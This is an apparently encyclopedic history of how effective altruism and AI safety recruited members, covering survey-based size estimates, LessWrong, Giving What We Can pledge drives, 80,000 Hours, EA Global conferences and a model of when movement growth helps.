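# How Effective Altruism and AI Safety Recruited: A History of Movement Building and Its Results

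## What effective altruism and AI safety are, and how their size is counted

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and acting on the answer. People also use the name for the community that grew up around the project from about 2009. Its members pay for malaria nets, campaign against battery cages for hens, work on preventing pandemics and try to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. AI safety is technical, policy and supporting work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The term also covers the people who do that work. Some run experiments on language models, some draft standards and laws, and others train newcomers or campaign in public.

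EA relies heavily on the claim that some ways of helping achieve far more than others. 80,000 Hours' *Building effective altruism* gives an example from work on HIV. By one published estimate, $1,000 of antiretroviral therapy buys one extra year of healthy life, while $1,000 spent on educating high-risk groups buys 27. If gaps of that size are common, a donor who chooses well can do far more good than one who simply gives more, and perhaps someone who changes how other people choose can too.

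The two communities share people, money and some history. Both overlap with the readership of LessWrong, a group blog about clear thinking whose regulars worried early about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend (EA Forum, *History of effective altruism*). By 2024, AI risks had drawn level with global health and poverty as the top cause among EA Survey respondents, according to *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*. But the overlap between the two communities is far from complete. A person can give to malaria charities for decades without having a view about AI, and much AI safety work now happens in universities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

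A few organisations did much of the recruiting or paid for it. GiveWell, set up by two former finance workers in 2007, researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective ones. Giving What We Can, launched in 2009, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, launched in 2011, studies which careers do the most good and advises people on choosing one. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was also founded in 2011, as a legal umbrella for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, and went on to run the EA Global conferences and support local groups. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of both communities. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000,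 did theoretical research on AI safety long before the field had a job market, and turned to advocacy in 2024.

### The multiplier argument

The case for recruiting is much the same in both communities. A recruiter might spend a year persuading people and bring in one person who does as much good as the recruiter could and would otherwise have done little. The recruiter has then traded a year of their own work for another person's whole career. Whether that is a good trade depends on how valuable the recruiter's own work would have been and how easily they can persuade people of equal ability.

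Matt Wage gave the boldest version of this argument in 2012, in 80,000 Hours' *The haste consideration*. He guessed that most people, if they were strategic about it, could recruit somebody at least as effective as themselves in under two years. Someone who spends two years recruiting one such person, then never does anything altruistic again, would do at least as much good as someone who does nothing altruistic for two years and then devotes their life to improving the world. Wage concluded that your next two years may matter more than all the rest. This follows only if the recruit matches the recruiter and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic.

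80,000 Hours made the claim more cautiously in a 2026 guide to careers in AI safety field-building. It said that someone who helps ten people into useful jobs earns credit for a fraction of what those people then do, and that the fraction depends on what they would have done anyway.

That proviso greatly weakens the argument for haste. Recruiting someone the movement would have reached three years later adds three years of work, not forty. In *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, Tomasik illustrated this with a toy series that might represent wealth or the size of a movement. It runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46 and then stays at 50 for fifteen periods, for a total of 884. Starting one period sooner raises the total to 933, a gain of only 5.5%, even though the numbers almost double each period at first. Tomasik also applied the naive reasoning to the past. If a movement grew at 50% a year,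 one activist's year of work in 1975 would have been worth that of nearly 200,000 people in 2005, which is hard to believe. He allowed one important exception. An early start could matter a great deal if human-level AI arrives while a movement is still growing steeply and the values of that moment become locked in.

Nine years after Wage's essay, Ryan Carey wrote in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that nobody in EA seemed to believe the haste consideration any more. He estimated that the movement had grown by more than 50% a year around 2010 and by about 10% a year in 2018–2020. He had also found recruiting easiest at the beginning, among close friends, and harder with each step beyond them. He thought some university students should spend a month recruiting full-time and others a year, but that the most able might do better to prepare for careers as academics or policymakers.

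Another argument for building a movement is that if nobody knows which problem will look most pressing in ten years, it makes sense to gather people who will switch to that problem when it emerges. Carey doubted that they would switch, since members had become set in their habits and many complained when leaders changed priorities. A commenter, AGB, replied that recruiting could still be worthwhile if most of them didn't. Suppose a year of recruiting yields two years of other people's work on cause P, and cause Q later turns out to be ten times better. If only a quarter of the recruits switch, the recruiter has still produced six months of work on Q, worth five years on P. Carey said this changed his mind on that point, but he still thought recruitment was a poor way to deal with uncertainty, partly because recruiters become more fixed in their own opinions as they promote them.

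*Building an Effective Altruism Community* also makes a bargaining argument. It imagines Alice, who cares most about poverty, and Bob, who cares most about animals. Each believes that a donation to community building helps their own cause 60% as much as a direct donation would. If both give to community building, each cause receives the equivalent of 1.2 direct donations, compared with one if each gives directly to their own cause. The article acknowledges two worries, that a movement recommending its own growth looks self-serving and that a community in which everyone recruits would never help anybody. Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, responded to the second worry in a comment that Tomasik quotes. He suggested that an organisation recruits better when it spends a large part of its time, maybe half, on direct work.

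### How many people there are

Effective altruism has no membership roll, so its size can only be estimated. The main source is the EA Survey, a voluntary questionnaire for people in the community. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, analysed the first survey, which 813 self-described members answered. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, now runs the survey.

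Later writers usually cite the estimate in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*. Respondents rated their own engagement from 1 to 5. Someone at level 3 has engaged with several articles, podcasts or events and sometimes considers EA principles when giving or choosing work. Level 4 means extensive contact, such as attending a conference or applying for career coaching. Level 5 means heavy involvement, such as running a local group or working for an EA organisation. Rethink Priorities called levels 4 and 5 "highly engaged", and everyone at level 3 or above "active".

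The survey had 926 highly engaged respondents. To estimate how many highly engaged people there were in total, the researchers estimated the response rate using groups whose size they knew independently. In a chat workspace shared by staff of three organisations, 11 of 28 people polled had taken the survey (39%). On the EA Forum, the community's main discussion site, 613 members had taken it, against 1,522 active accounts (40%). In local groups, 907 members had taken it, against 2,124 regular attendees (43%). At a 40% response rate, there would be 2,315 highly engaged people.

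The wider total is much less certain because less engaged people are less likely to see the survey or take it, and nobody knows how much less likely. The active community numbered about 4,800 if 30% of level 3 people responded, and more than 9,600 if 10% did. Rethink Priorities' model gave an estimate of 6,500, with a 90% interval from 4,700 to 10,000.

Another common figure, 7,400, is for 2020, though some sources, such as Giving What We Can's *Community building for effective altruism*, date it to 2019. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reached it in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) by adding 14% growth to the 6,500 estimate, after the method was rerun on the next year's survey. That growth is somewhat doubtful because, as Todd explained in a talk later published as 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, about as many people as before had called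 themselves engaged, and the increase came from a lower estimate of the response rate. He put the plausible range for growth at zero to 30%.

Other counts from the same period give very different totals because they measure different things. Moss, in *Local EA group organizers survey 2019*, added up the attendance that organisers reported, while a participant in the forum thread *What is the size of the EA community?* used the number of members in a Facebook group.

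| What a person had to do | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribe to the 80,000 Hours newsletter (2021) | about 150,000 | 80,000 Hours |
| Donate through GiveWell (2017) | over 24,000 | Rethink Priorities |
| Join the EA Facebook group (2019) | 17,571 | *What is the size of the EA community?* |
| Have some contact with a local group (2019) | 14,392 | Moss |
| Be "active", level 3 or above (2019) | about 6,500 | Rethink Priorities |
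| Be "highly engaged", level 4 or 5 (2019) | about 2,315 | Rethink Priorities |
| Attend a local group regularly (2019) | 2,124 | Moss |

Pledges are an awkward measure of the community's size. Giving What We Can had about 4,400 members at the time of the 2018 survey, and 843 of them, or 19%, answered it. If the whole community had responded at that rate, it would have had around 13,000 people, double the later estimate. Rethink Priorities rejected this calculation because many people sign a giving pledge but have no other involvement in EA.

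### Why the measures disagree about growth

The number of committed members is a stock, which is how much of something exists at a given moment. The number of people who first hear of EA this year is a flow, which is how much arrives or leaves over a year. Google searches and web traffic are rough proxies for that flow. Because search interest in EA had been flat since 2015, *Why Hasn’t Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?* could be based on the premise that EA had not grown, while Todd maintained that the movement was growing.

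Both could be right, because if a constant number of people join each year and a fixed share of members leave, membership grows until departures equal arrivals. Todd guessed that about 3% of highly engaged members left each year and that their number would eventually settle near 10,000, which implies roughly 300 arrivals a year. At those rates, a community of 2,300 would grow by about 10% in the first year without any increase in recruitment. The result depends heavily on the leaving rate, which Todd called very uncertain. If 10% left each year, the same 300 arrivals would sustain a community of only 3,000.

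The survey also misses most of the newest recruits, because people often take several years to get from first hearing of EA to filling it in, and longer to call themselves highly engaged. A boom or slump in outreach therefore shows up in web traffic immediately but in the count of committed members much later.

Event attendance falls somewhere between the two. The main annual conference grew from about 75 people in 2013 to 1,000 in 2016, but 2,152 people applied to the 2016 conference, so attendance probably reflected the organisers' choices as well as demand. *CEA is growing again*, by Li, McCurdy and colleagues, reported a 25% rise in programme participants for 2025, but participant counts may also reflect organisers' choices.

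Money can also be counted as a stock or a flow. In 2021 Todd estimated that about $46 billion was committed to EA and that donors gave away about $420 million a year, around 1% of the stock. The committed funds had grown almost fivefold since 2015, much faster than the number of people. Some 85% of them came from two fortunes, Moskovitz's and that of the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX went bankrupt in 2022, which wiped out $16.5 billion of the estimate. Todd also discounted ordinary pledges, counting $2.3 billion of Giving What We Can pledges as $0.5 billion because he assumed that 80% of the money would never arrive. "Money moved", the sum that donors give to the charities an organisation recommends, needs no such discount because it counts only gifts already made, but it is a poor measure of how many people are giving or how committed they are.

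The usual measure of AI safety's size is the number of full-time jobs. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists organisations and estimates the staff of each from its website. Its total is about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, and about 600 of the 2025 total are technical. Counting jobs suits a professional field better than surveying attitudes would, but it is not always clear which jobs belong to the field. A reader at one listed institute, which the analysis credited with 25 jobs, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. An academic working on technical safety replied that undercounting was the larger error, because many researchers do such work outside any organisation that calls itself an AI safety group. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 jobs and once with 40.

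Definitions can change the count by more than any of these errors. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation founded in 2021, now hold full-time AI safety jobs. That figure and the count of 1,100 for the whole field probably rely on quite different definitions of an "AI safety job". Otherwise, almost everyone in AI safety would have taken a course from this one small provider.

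## Blogs, a giving pledge and career advice, 2000–2012

*Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) describes at least four overlapping groups that merged into effective altruism between 2008 and 2012. The Singularity Institute and LessWrong readers worried about AI. GiveWell and its donors compared charities. Utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, talked on the web forum Felicifia. In Oxford, a circle of philosophers and students started Giving What We Can and then 80,000 Hours. What the groups asked of newcomers ranged from many hours of reading to giving away a tenth of their lifetime income.

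### The Singularity Institute and LessWrong

The Singularity Institute was MIRI's name until 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first Yudkowsky simply told people about the danger. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, this attracted people who were interested in future technology but not necessarily able to reason well about it. When he argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, or that machines with quite different goals might all seek the same resources, listeners mostly replied with whatever the subject brought to mind.

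Yudkowsky began by teaching more basic ideas, in a long series of essays about probability, decision-making and common errors of judgement. He published them first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, which he started in February 2009 with those posts as its seed material (*Timeline of the rationality community*). Readers call the collection the Sequences. One essay from 2007 dealt with scope insensitivity, the habit of caring about as much for a few victims as for a great many. Someone who has come to see that as a mistake may be readier to hear that a small chance of human extinction deserves a lot of attention. MIRI uses the term "indirect outreach" for teaching ideas that make the case for AI safety easier to understand before making the case itself.

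The essays were meant to recruit people. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) listed "Recruit supporters via LessWrong.com" among its tasks, along with posting often enough to keep the site active and supplying material for local meetups. It also proposed encouraging critical thinking in the wider world, because the institute needed more critical thinkers as recruits, project workers and donors. By then LessWrong had over 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in more than 25 places.

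Far fewer people took part in the site than visited it. *2011 Survey Results* reports 1,090 responses, more than six times as many as in 2009, but confirms only 519 of the respondents as having posted there. Of the 1,090, 89% were men, 43% were students and about a third were computer scientists. Their average age was 27. Most had found the site through other writing on the internet.

| How respondents came to LessWrong (2011) | Number | Share |
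|---|---|---|
| Already there in the Overcoming Bias days | 302 | 27.7% |
| Another blog | 259 | 23.8% |
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 196 | 18.0% |
| A friend | 121 | 11.1% |
| A search engine | 96 | 8.8% |
| A class at school | 1 | 0.1% |

It is harder to say whether the site made people worry about AI. When asked which catastrophe they feared most, 180 respondents (16.5%) chose unfriendly AI and 194 chose an engineered pandemic. A reader then reanalysed 822 of the responses and found that people who were more involved in the site were more likely to choose AI. The measure of involvement combined time on the site, the amount of the Sequences read and points from other users. The essays may have persuaded these people, but people who already feared AI also had more reason to keep reading and stay.

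### The novel

In February 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online, one chapter at a time. In this retelling, Harry already knows a lot of science when he arrives at Hogwarts, and he tries to work out the rules of magic by experiment. The serial ran until March 2015. Less than two years after it began, almost a fifth of respondents to the LessWrong survey had come to the site through it.

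MIRI's review has better evidence of the novel's effect on AI safety. People who gave money or did useful research for the first time were usually asked how they had become involved, and their stories were traced back to a first contact. By the end of 2013, the novel was the most common first contact and the Sequences came second. Unlike web traffic, this counts only people who had given money or done useful research. But it is one person's informal tally, and some of those people might have found their way to MIRI without the novel.

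MIRI thought the novel valuable enough to keep Yudkowsky on salary while he wrote it. In 2013 it also gave schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters. The paperback stopped in the middle of chapter 17, so readers had to go to the website to continue the story, and that chapter had unusually many visits there. MIRI guessed that the paperback sent between 100 and 400 people a month to the site. MIRI's talks about AI at Stanford, Oxford and several technology companies drew between 15 and 40 people each and produced no sign of new support. Talks at a 2013 gathering of effective altruists did bring in donations, and MIRI thought this was because the audience already accepted much of the argument.

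### Summits, fellows and rationality camps

The Singularity Institute's most visible activity was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that drew about 1,000 attendees and national press coverage and made a small profit. The institute said the Summit occasionally brought in researchers, and named three speakers who went on to do relevant work: the philosopher David Chalmers, Steve Omohundro and James Miller. But Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, remarked in notes of a conversation with the institute that many accomplished people spoke at the Summit but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out (Karnofsky 2011).

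The same notes describe a fellowship that brought interesting people to live and work with the staff for a few months. It cost about $15,000 a month, and donations nearly covered it. The whole institute spent around $500,000 a year. The previous year it had raised between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. On such a small budget, one wealthy convert could matter more than a large conference audience. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone who could refute the institute's ideas. He found nobody and became a donor.

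In the summer of 2011 the institute replaced the fellowship with a "Rationality Boot Camp" and also ran a shorter "Minicamp". Both taught reasoning in person. The institute wanted another organisation to take over this teaching, and in 2012 the new Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) did so with its own workshops. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) says that most of the past year's outreach and education came through the Summit and CFAR.

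Then the institute largely stopped recruiting the public. It sold the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012 and turned to mathematical research. MIRI (2013) said that the Summit had brought its mission to thousands of people, but that the value of reaching more was unclear. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, which had more prestige than the institute, were also starting to speak about AI risk. The institute lacked researchers, and wrote that very few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to contribute to strategic research on AI risk. Its first mathematics workshop, in November 2012, had four participants. MIRI deliberately kept such workshops small, but after twelve years it had far more readers than people who could do the research.

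### Giving What We Can and the pledge

GiveWell's founders, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, belonged to a group of colleagues who wanted to find the best charities for their own donations and discovered that good data often did not exist. The two left to look for it full-time, and other members of the group paid for the work. GiveWell published its reasoning on a blog from December 2006, and anyone could use the research without joining anything.

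Giving What We Can asked for much more. When Toby Ord was a student, friends often told him that if he believed what he said about ethics, he should give all his money to people starving in Africa. They meant to show that his views led to an absurd conclusion, but the EA Forum history quotes him as finding the suggestion "increasingly sensible". He had read Peter Singer, the philosopher who argued in 1972 that failing to give to distant people in need is like walking past a child drowning in a pond. The Fred Hollows Foundation, a charity that treats eye disease, could cure a person of blindness for about £24. Ord calculated that if he earned a professor's salary and went on living like a student, he could pay for about 42,000 cures over his life, which comes to roughly £1 million.

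He initially decided to give alone, but found that friends and colleagues wanted to make a similar promise. In November 2009 he launched Giving What We Can with William MacAskill, a fellow Oxford philosopher, and Bernadette Young. Giving What We Can (2019) and the organisation's other anniversary posts put the number of founding members at 23, while Kaufman (2023), in *When Did EA Start?*, remembers 30. Membership reached 64 a year later and 1,000 in 2015. Volunteers ran the organisation until the summer of 2012.

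The 10% pledge suits students because it applies to future income. They have little to give now, but they can commit before they get used to spending a salary. Even so, MacAskill, who was living on a few thousand pounds a year, recalled in a later post by Giving What We Can that pledging felt "really quite scary". Because members join a society, other people know about their promise, and dropping it would cause some embarrassment. A definite figure of 10% is also easier for friends to copy than a general call to "give more", which leaves each person to decide how much is enough.

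This account of why a public pledge binds people and spreads is plausible, but the early numbers don't test it. The launch attracted a lot of press, and some of the first members would surely have given generously anyway. The first 64 members had pledged $21 million, or about $330,000 each, but most of that had yet to be given. If 80% of pledged money is never given, as Todd later assumed, the total would be about $4 million.

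### 80,000 Hours and earning to give

Pledging a share of your income raises the question of how you should earn it. In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started a careers project called High Impact Careers. It launched publicly that autumn as 80,000 Hours, named after roughly the number of hours in a working life. MacAskill (2014) writes in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* that the project moved the Oxford group's attention from charity to the whole of a person's life. The directors were also coming to think that the best thing each of them could do was to persuade others to do good effectively.

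The advice that became best known was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Brian Tomasik had written about the idea in 2006, before 80,000 Hours existed. In January 2010 Anthis, then a high-school student in Texas, asked on the Felicifia forum which careers a utilitarian should consider. Other users suggested direct service, movement-building and "professional philanthropy", their name for earning to give. Sam Bankman-Fried, who later co-founded FTX, was a member of the forum.

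The argument follows from Ord's calculation. Suppose a charity worker earns £30,000 and gives 10%, which pays for 125 cures a year at £24 each. A banker who earns £150,000 and gives half pays for 3,125. The charity worker also does good at work, but the charity might have filled the post with somebody almost as capable, while the next person to take the banker's job would probably not have given away half the salary. On these assumptions, the banker has the larger counterfactual effect.

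Earning to give was convenient advice for a young movement with very few jobs to offer. A programmer or mathematician could follow it without changing profession, and the LessWrong survey suggests that the movement could reach many such people. But the comparison fails if the job does serious harm or the donor loses interest, and it matters less once a cause has more money than capable people. The last point did the most to change the advice. The EA Forum history says that the main organisations began to play down earning to give around 2015, partly because billionaires had committed large sums.

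### One name for several groups

People moved between these groups before the groups had a common name. In December 2010 Roko Mijic ran a contest on LessWrong for the best essay on efficient charity, which Scott Alexander won. One early participant recalls in *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism* that friends had recommended Overcoming Bias and LessWrong from 2008, with little success. In early 2010 Tomasik sent the participant some LessWrong posts about utilitarianism, which resonated because the participant had been following GiveWell. Another reader, in *Effective altruism*, remembers discovering the ideas through LessWrong in 2011 or 2012 and agreeing with them, but doing nothing about it.

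The Oxford organisations Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted to hire staff, so they planned to register together as one charity, which needed a name. They also needed a word for the people they were trying to recruit. The usual term was the joking "super-hardcore do-gooder", and MacAskill complained in an email that October that "do-gooder" was an obstacle.

They brainstormed a shortlist of fifteen names, including Rational Altruist Community, Effective Utilitarian Community, Evidence-based Charity Association, High Impact Alliance and Big Visions Network. MacAskill, who favoured "effective altruism", lists seventeen voters, all connected with the two organisations. "Centre for Effective Altruism" won by a clear margin on 5 December 2011, though his later paper *The Definition of Effective Altruism* gives the date as 3 December. Yudkowsky had already written of an "effective altruist"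 in 2007, and a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" had appeared on a wiki about the singularity in 2003.

The voters were naming a legal entity they expected the public would never notice, and MacAskill thought the idea was too abstract to catch on. In March 2012 Kaufman listed eight names still in use for the movement and was leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". In February 2013 he added a note to *A Name for a Movement?* saying that the community had settled on "Effective Altruism".

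The name "effective altruism" covered careers, which "charity" would have left out, and didn't tie everyone to one moral theory, as "utilitarian" would have. A common label also let people recruit for the whole set of ideas. In June 2012 Anthis and Mark Lee, of Leverage Research, launched The High Impact Network (THINK), which Anthis describes as the first network of student groups devoted explicitly to the emerging community. It faded within a couple of years as the groups became more independent. A Facebook group for effective altruists followed in November 2012 and eventually became the main place for online discussion. Carl Shulman, a researcher at MIRI, provided research and careers advice for CEA in 2013, and MIRI believed that this measurably increased the money and attention going to long-term causes, including AI.

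But people who shared the label disagreed about what counts as a good reason to act. In 2011, Karnofsky had told the Singularity Institute that he accepted many of its most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI could threaten human existence. But he doubted that it had the right team or approach, and he refused to support a project merely because it had a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount of good. The institute said it didn't rely on that argument either. Karnofsky published a full critique on LessWrong in May 2012, where it was widely read. GiveWell looked for evidence that a charity worked, and no such evidence could exist for preventing a catastrophe that had never happened.

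Giving What We Can was concerned only with global poverty when its first members signed its pledge, Kaufman points out, but by 2013 they belonged to a community that also promoted work on AI and animal welfare. Advocates of the smaller causes had to argue for a place in it. Anthis recalls that parts of the movement were hostile to animal advocacy, and that he "ruffled a lot of feathers" to get it onto the programme of the main conference in 2015.

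## Books, conferences and a theory of when growth helps, 2013–2016

Peter Singer gave a TED talk on effective altruism in 2013, and the number of small donors to GiveWell began to grow faster soon afterwards. Before that, growth had been steady. Reflective Disequilibrium's *Recent linear growth at Giving What We Can* (2014) found that Giving What We Can had added about the same number of members in each of the previous three years. GiveWell's yearly gains in donors and money moved were also about constant from 2010 to 2012, excluding Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. These steady gains were evidence against the multiplier argument. If members recruit other members, a society that doubles in size should gain people about twice as fast. A constant yearly gain suggests that most newcomers joined for other reasons, such as press coverage.

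Over the next three years the organisations tried to speed up growth with books, conferences and pledge drives.

### Two books and a bigger conference

The first Effective Altruism Summit, in 2013, was a week-long gathering in a house in the San Francisco Bay Area. One account puts attendance at 60, though the usual figure is 75. *Effective Altruism Summit Day 1*, from The Life You Can Save, the charity that grew out of Singer's book on poverty, describes introductions from eight organisations, including Giving What We Can, MIRI and an animal advocacy group. Almost everyone there was already involved. In 2014 the organisers kept a small retreat in this style and added a larger weekend conference, which *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014) advertised to LessWrong readers.

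CEA had meanwhile set up Effective Altruism Outreach to enlarge and strengthen the movement. In *Effective Altruism Outreach needs your donations*, the project said it would coordinate the 2015 launches of Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. It wanted effective altruism to become so prominent that anyone hosting a media discussion of philanthropy would feel obliged to include an effective altruist view. But the team's *Assessing EA Outreach’s media coverage in 2014* called the value of mainstream attention "highly unclear" and acknowledged that the effort might attract a lot of attention and achieve little.

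The team's spending on the books was also a long shot, because most books sell poorly and only a few become bestsellers. Judging by the advances, the team guessed that publishers expected lifetime sales of about 20,000 copies for Singer's book and 60,000 for MacAskill's. Together, the two books sold a little over 17,000 copies in 2015.

Sales are weak evidence of what readers did next. Whittington, Low and Allis described a New Zealand scheme that gave away 250 copies of *Doing Good Better* from September 2016. Only 80 recipients had answered the follow-up survey, and they probably didn't include people who never opened the book. The organisers thought the giveaway was well worth doing but admitted that their method was not robust.

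The Summit became EA Global in 2015, with conferences in three cities. HuffPost's *Elon Musk, Superintelligence, and Maximizing Social Good*, written by an attendee, reports that over 800 people applied to the conference at Google's offices in California and over 400 attended. About 300 people were expected in Oxford and 100 in Melbourne. The organisers of the Google event chose equal numbers of committed members, people with looser ties and newcomers. Joey Savoie, who had co-founded the fundraising group Charity Science, was surprised to meet so many newcomers and suggested separate introductory and advanced events.

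Elon Musk appeared on a panel about AI safety at the Google conference. The HuffPost writer called the panel the centrepiece of the weekend, but Amy Labenz, who produced the next year's conference for CEA, called it a side event. She wrote that the marketing had featured Musk so prominently that people took him for the face of EA Global and came away thinking the conference was about technology and AI risk. The organisers had not intended that, and in 2016 they made no special effort to attract famous speakers.

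The 2016 conference in Berkeley had about 80 speakers and 1,000 attendees. It cost around $250,000, not counting staff time and travel, and tickets and sponsorship covered all but about $20,000. The high number of applications is a poor measure of demand, because fewer applicants than expected attended and CEA pushed for more. Some people found CEA's emails too persistent or misleading.

Labenz also tried to measure the conference's effects with a survey a week later. Of the roughly 90 people who answered, 14% said they had significantly changed their life plans, 27% said they had changed how much they meant to give, and 5% said they had taken the Giving What We Can pledge. She warned against applying these percentages to all attendees. The pledge records support her caution, since only 23 attendees, or about 2%, signed at the conference or in the following weeks. Just three said they had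 first heard of Giving What We Can at the conference, so it seems to have drawn pledges mainly from people who already knew of the organization.

### Pledge drives and what grew

Giving What We Can grew from 391 members to more than 800 during 2014, and its local chapters from 15 to 26 (Giving What We Can (2014)). By mid-2015 it had 1,118 members and about 40 chapters, according to its *Highlights from 2015* (2015). *Giving What We Can's 6 monthly update* (2016) reports 1,599 members in January 2016, when the organisation already doubted it would reach its target of 2,000 by the summer.

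Much of this growth came in bursts. Ravi Patel, of the Cambridge chapter, organised a pledge drive over the winter of 2014–15, and 223 people joined in December and January. Another 366 joined in the other ten months of that reporting year, or about 37 a month, so the two winter months brought in roughly 150 more people than usual. Some of those extra people would have joined without the drive, since people think about giving in December and make resolutions in January.

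Besides running the drive, Giving What We Can had widened its pledge from global poverty to any cause in late 2014. Since 2013 it had also let people sign up online instead of posting a signed paper form. But 83 of the winter's new members had responded to the drive's Facebook event, so the wider pledge can't explain the whole surge. *The importance of GWWC cohort data* also raised the worry that easier and broader pledges attract people less attached to the idea. A member who joined online in 2015 may be worth less than one who posted a form in 2010, but the membership total counts them equally.

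*Tentative summary of the Giving What We Can...* estimates that a second drive, the following winter, brought in 60 to 90 people who would not otherwise have pledged in that period. Some of them might have pledged in March anyway, in which case the drive only brought their pledges forward by a few months. CEA then put its whole organisation behind a third drive, from October 2016 to January 2017. *Giving What We Can is still growing* reports that membership rose by 80% more in those months than in the next-best four-month period.

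The same post reports that growth later slowed less than its author had predicted, which suggests that the earlier promotion mattered less than staff believed. But the author had worked at Giving What We Can in 2012 and 2013 and remembered how slowly it grew before anyone promoted the pledge.

Other measures rose too. Hurford and Savoie, in *Is EA Growing?*, collected figures for three years running from September to August.

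| Measure | 2014–15 | 2015–16 | 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google interest in "effective altruism" (relative score) | 16.9 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
| Desktop views of the Wikipedia article | 51,100 | 70,500 | 77,800 |
| EA Forum page views | 309,961 | 345,202 | 390,463 |
| New EA newsletter subscribers | hardly existed | 11,167 | 35,554 |
| 80,000 Hours career changes, weighted by estimated impact | 185 | 631 | 1,202 |

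Hurford and Savoie thought growth looked roughly linear, but said that two or three data points per measure were too few to be sure. They also pointed out that some of these numbers rise when an organisation spends money on them. For example, the newsletter's staff advertised heavily on Facebook in late 2016 and early 2017. The number of subscribers roughly tripled, but the number of people opening the emails rose by only 50–100%.

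The publicity campaign's share of the wider growth is hard to determine. The evidence is strongest for *Doing Good Better*, which 72 people mentioned when they joined Giving What We Can after July 2015, about 11% of the new members. Fewer than ten pledges could be attributed to EA Global 2015, most of them made after staff contacted participants individually. Public interest in AI was also rising, helped by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and would probably have led some people to EA without any campaign.

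### Awareness and inclination

In May 2015, in the middle of this campaign, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project in Oxford published *How valuable is movement growth?*, a paper on when such efforts make sense. It described each person by two quantities: awareness, which is how much they know about the movement, and inclination, which is how favourably they regard it or would regard it if they knew more. People who are high on both make up the movement, while those who know a lot about it and dislike it make up the opposition.

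At first most people know nothing. As they learn, their awareness rises and their inclination may shift a little in either direction. Supporters spread the word and improve other people's opinions, while opponents make them worse. Growth therefore feeds on itself until the movement reaches one of four long-term states:

- **Saturation:** the movement has enough people to do all the useful work, and further growth is unnecessary.
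- **Collapse:** people turn against the movement or lose interest, and it shrinks away.
- **Controversy:** nearly everyone knows about it, some actively support it and many do not. Cotton-Barratt's example is abortion.
- **Acceptance:** nearly everyone knows about it and agrees, as with removing lead from consumer products.

He then compared two kinds of outreach. Publicity, such as a stunt that many newspapers report, mainly raises awareness. Advocacy, such as a persuasive newspaper article, reaches fewer people but aims to improve their inclination.

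If the movement's final size is fixed, outreach can only bring it forward in time. Cotton-Barratt gave a formula for the gain:

*benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained*

If a movement of 10,000 people gains ten a day and will eventually reach 100,000, ten extra recruits put it one day ahead of schedule. The benefit is a day's work from 90,000 people, or about 250 years of one person's work, so each recruit is worth about 25 years. If the movement will stop at 20,000, each recruit is worth only about two and a half years. In this situation publicity usually beats advocacy because it gets the movement to its final size sooner. He allowed an exception, since publicity also creates opponents sooner, and they could slow everything down.

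The answer can reverse if reputation affects the final size. Suppose the same movement is heading for one million members, and a controversial campaign would attract 300 people but permanently put off 1% of those who might have joined. That 1% is only 100 people today, so the campaign seems to gain more people than it loses, but it will be 10,000 people at full size. Over the twenty years after growth stops, the campaign prevents more than twice as much work as it adds.

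Small changes in attitude can greatly affect a movement's size because active supporters come from the far end of the range of opinion. Cotton-Barratt imagined a population of about a billion people whose support for a movement follows a normal distribution. If only people at least 3.8 standard deviations above average join, the movement has 72,000 members. If the threshold falls to 3.7, it gains another 35,000.

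He concluded that awareness should come first when the movement's maximum size is fixed, when nearly everyone joins once they know enough, when early work is much more valuable than later work, or when inclination is very hard to shift. Inclination and avoiding controversy matter most when people take their opinions from those around them, when the movement's reputation could greatly affect its final size, or when the work needs political agreement.

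He thought effective altruism would most likely become controversial, and that it might have millions of members within twenty to fifty years. He therefore preferred advocacy to publicity. He advised members to avoid moralising and needless hostility, to keep their opinions on divisive subjects to themselves when speaking for the movement, and to win over good communicators early. In the Cotton-Barratt discussion thread, he suggested presenting giving as an opportunity, because the claim that people have a duty to give seemed most likely to provoke hostility.

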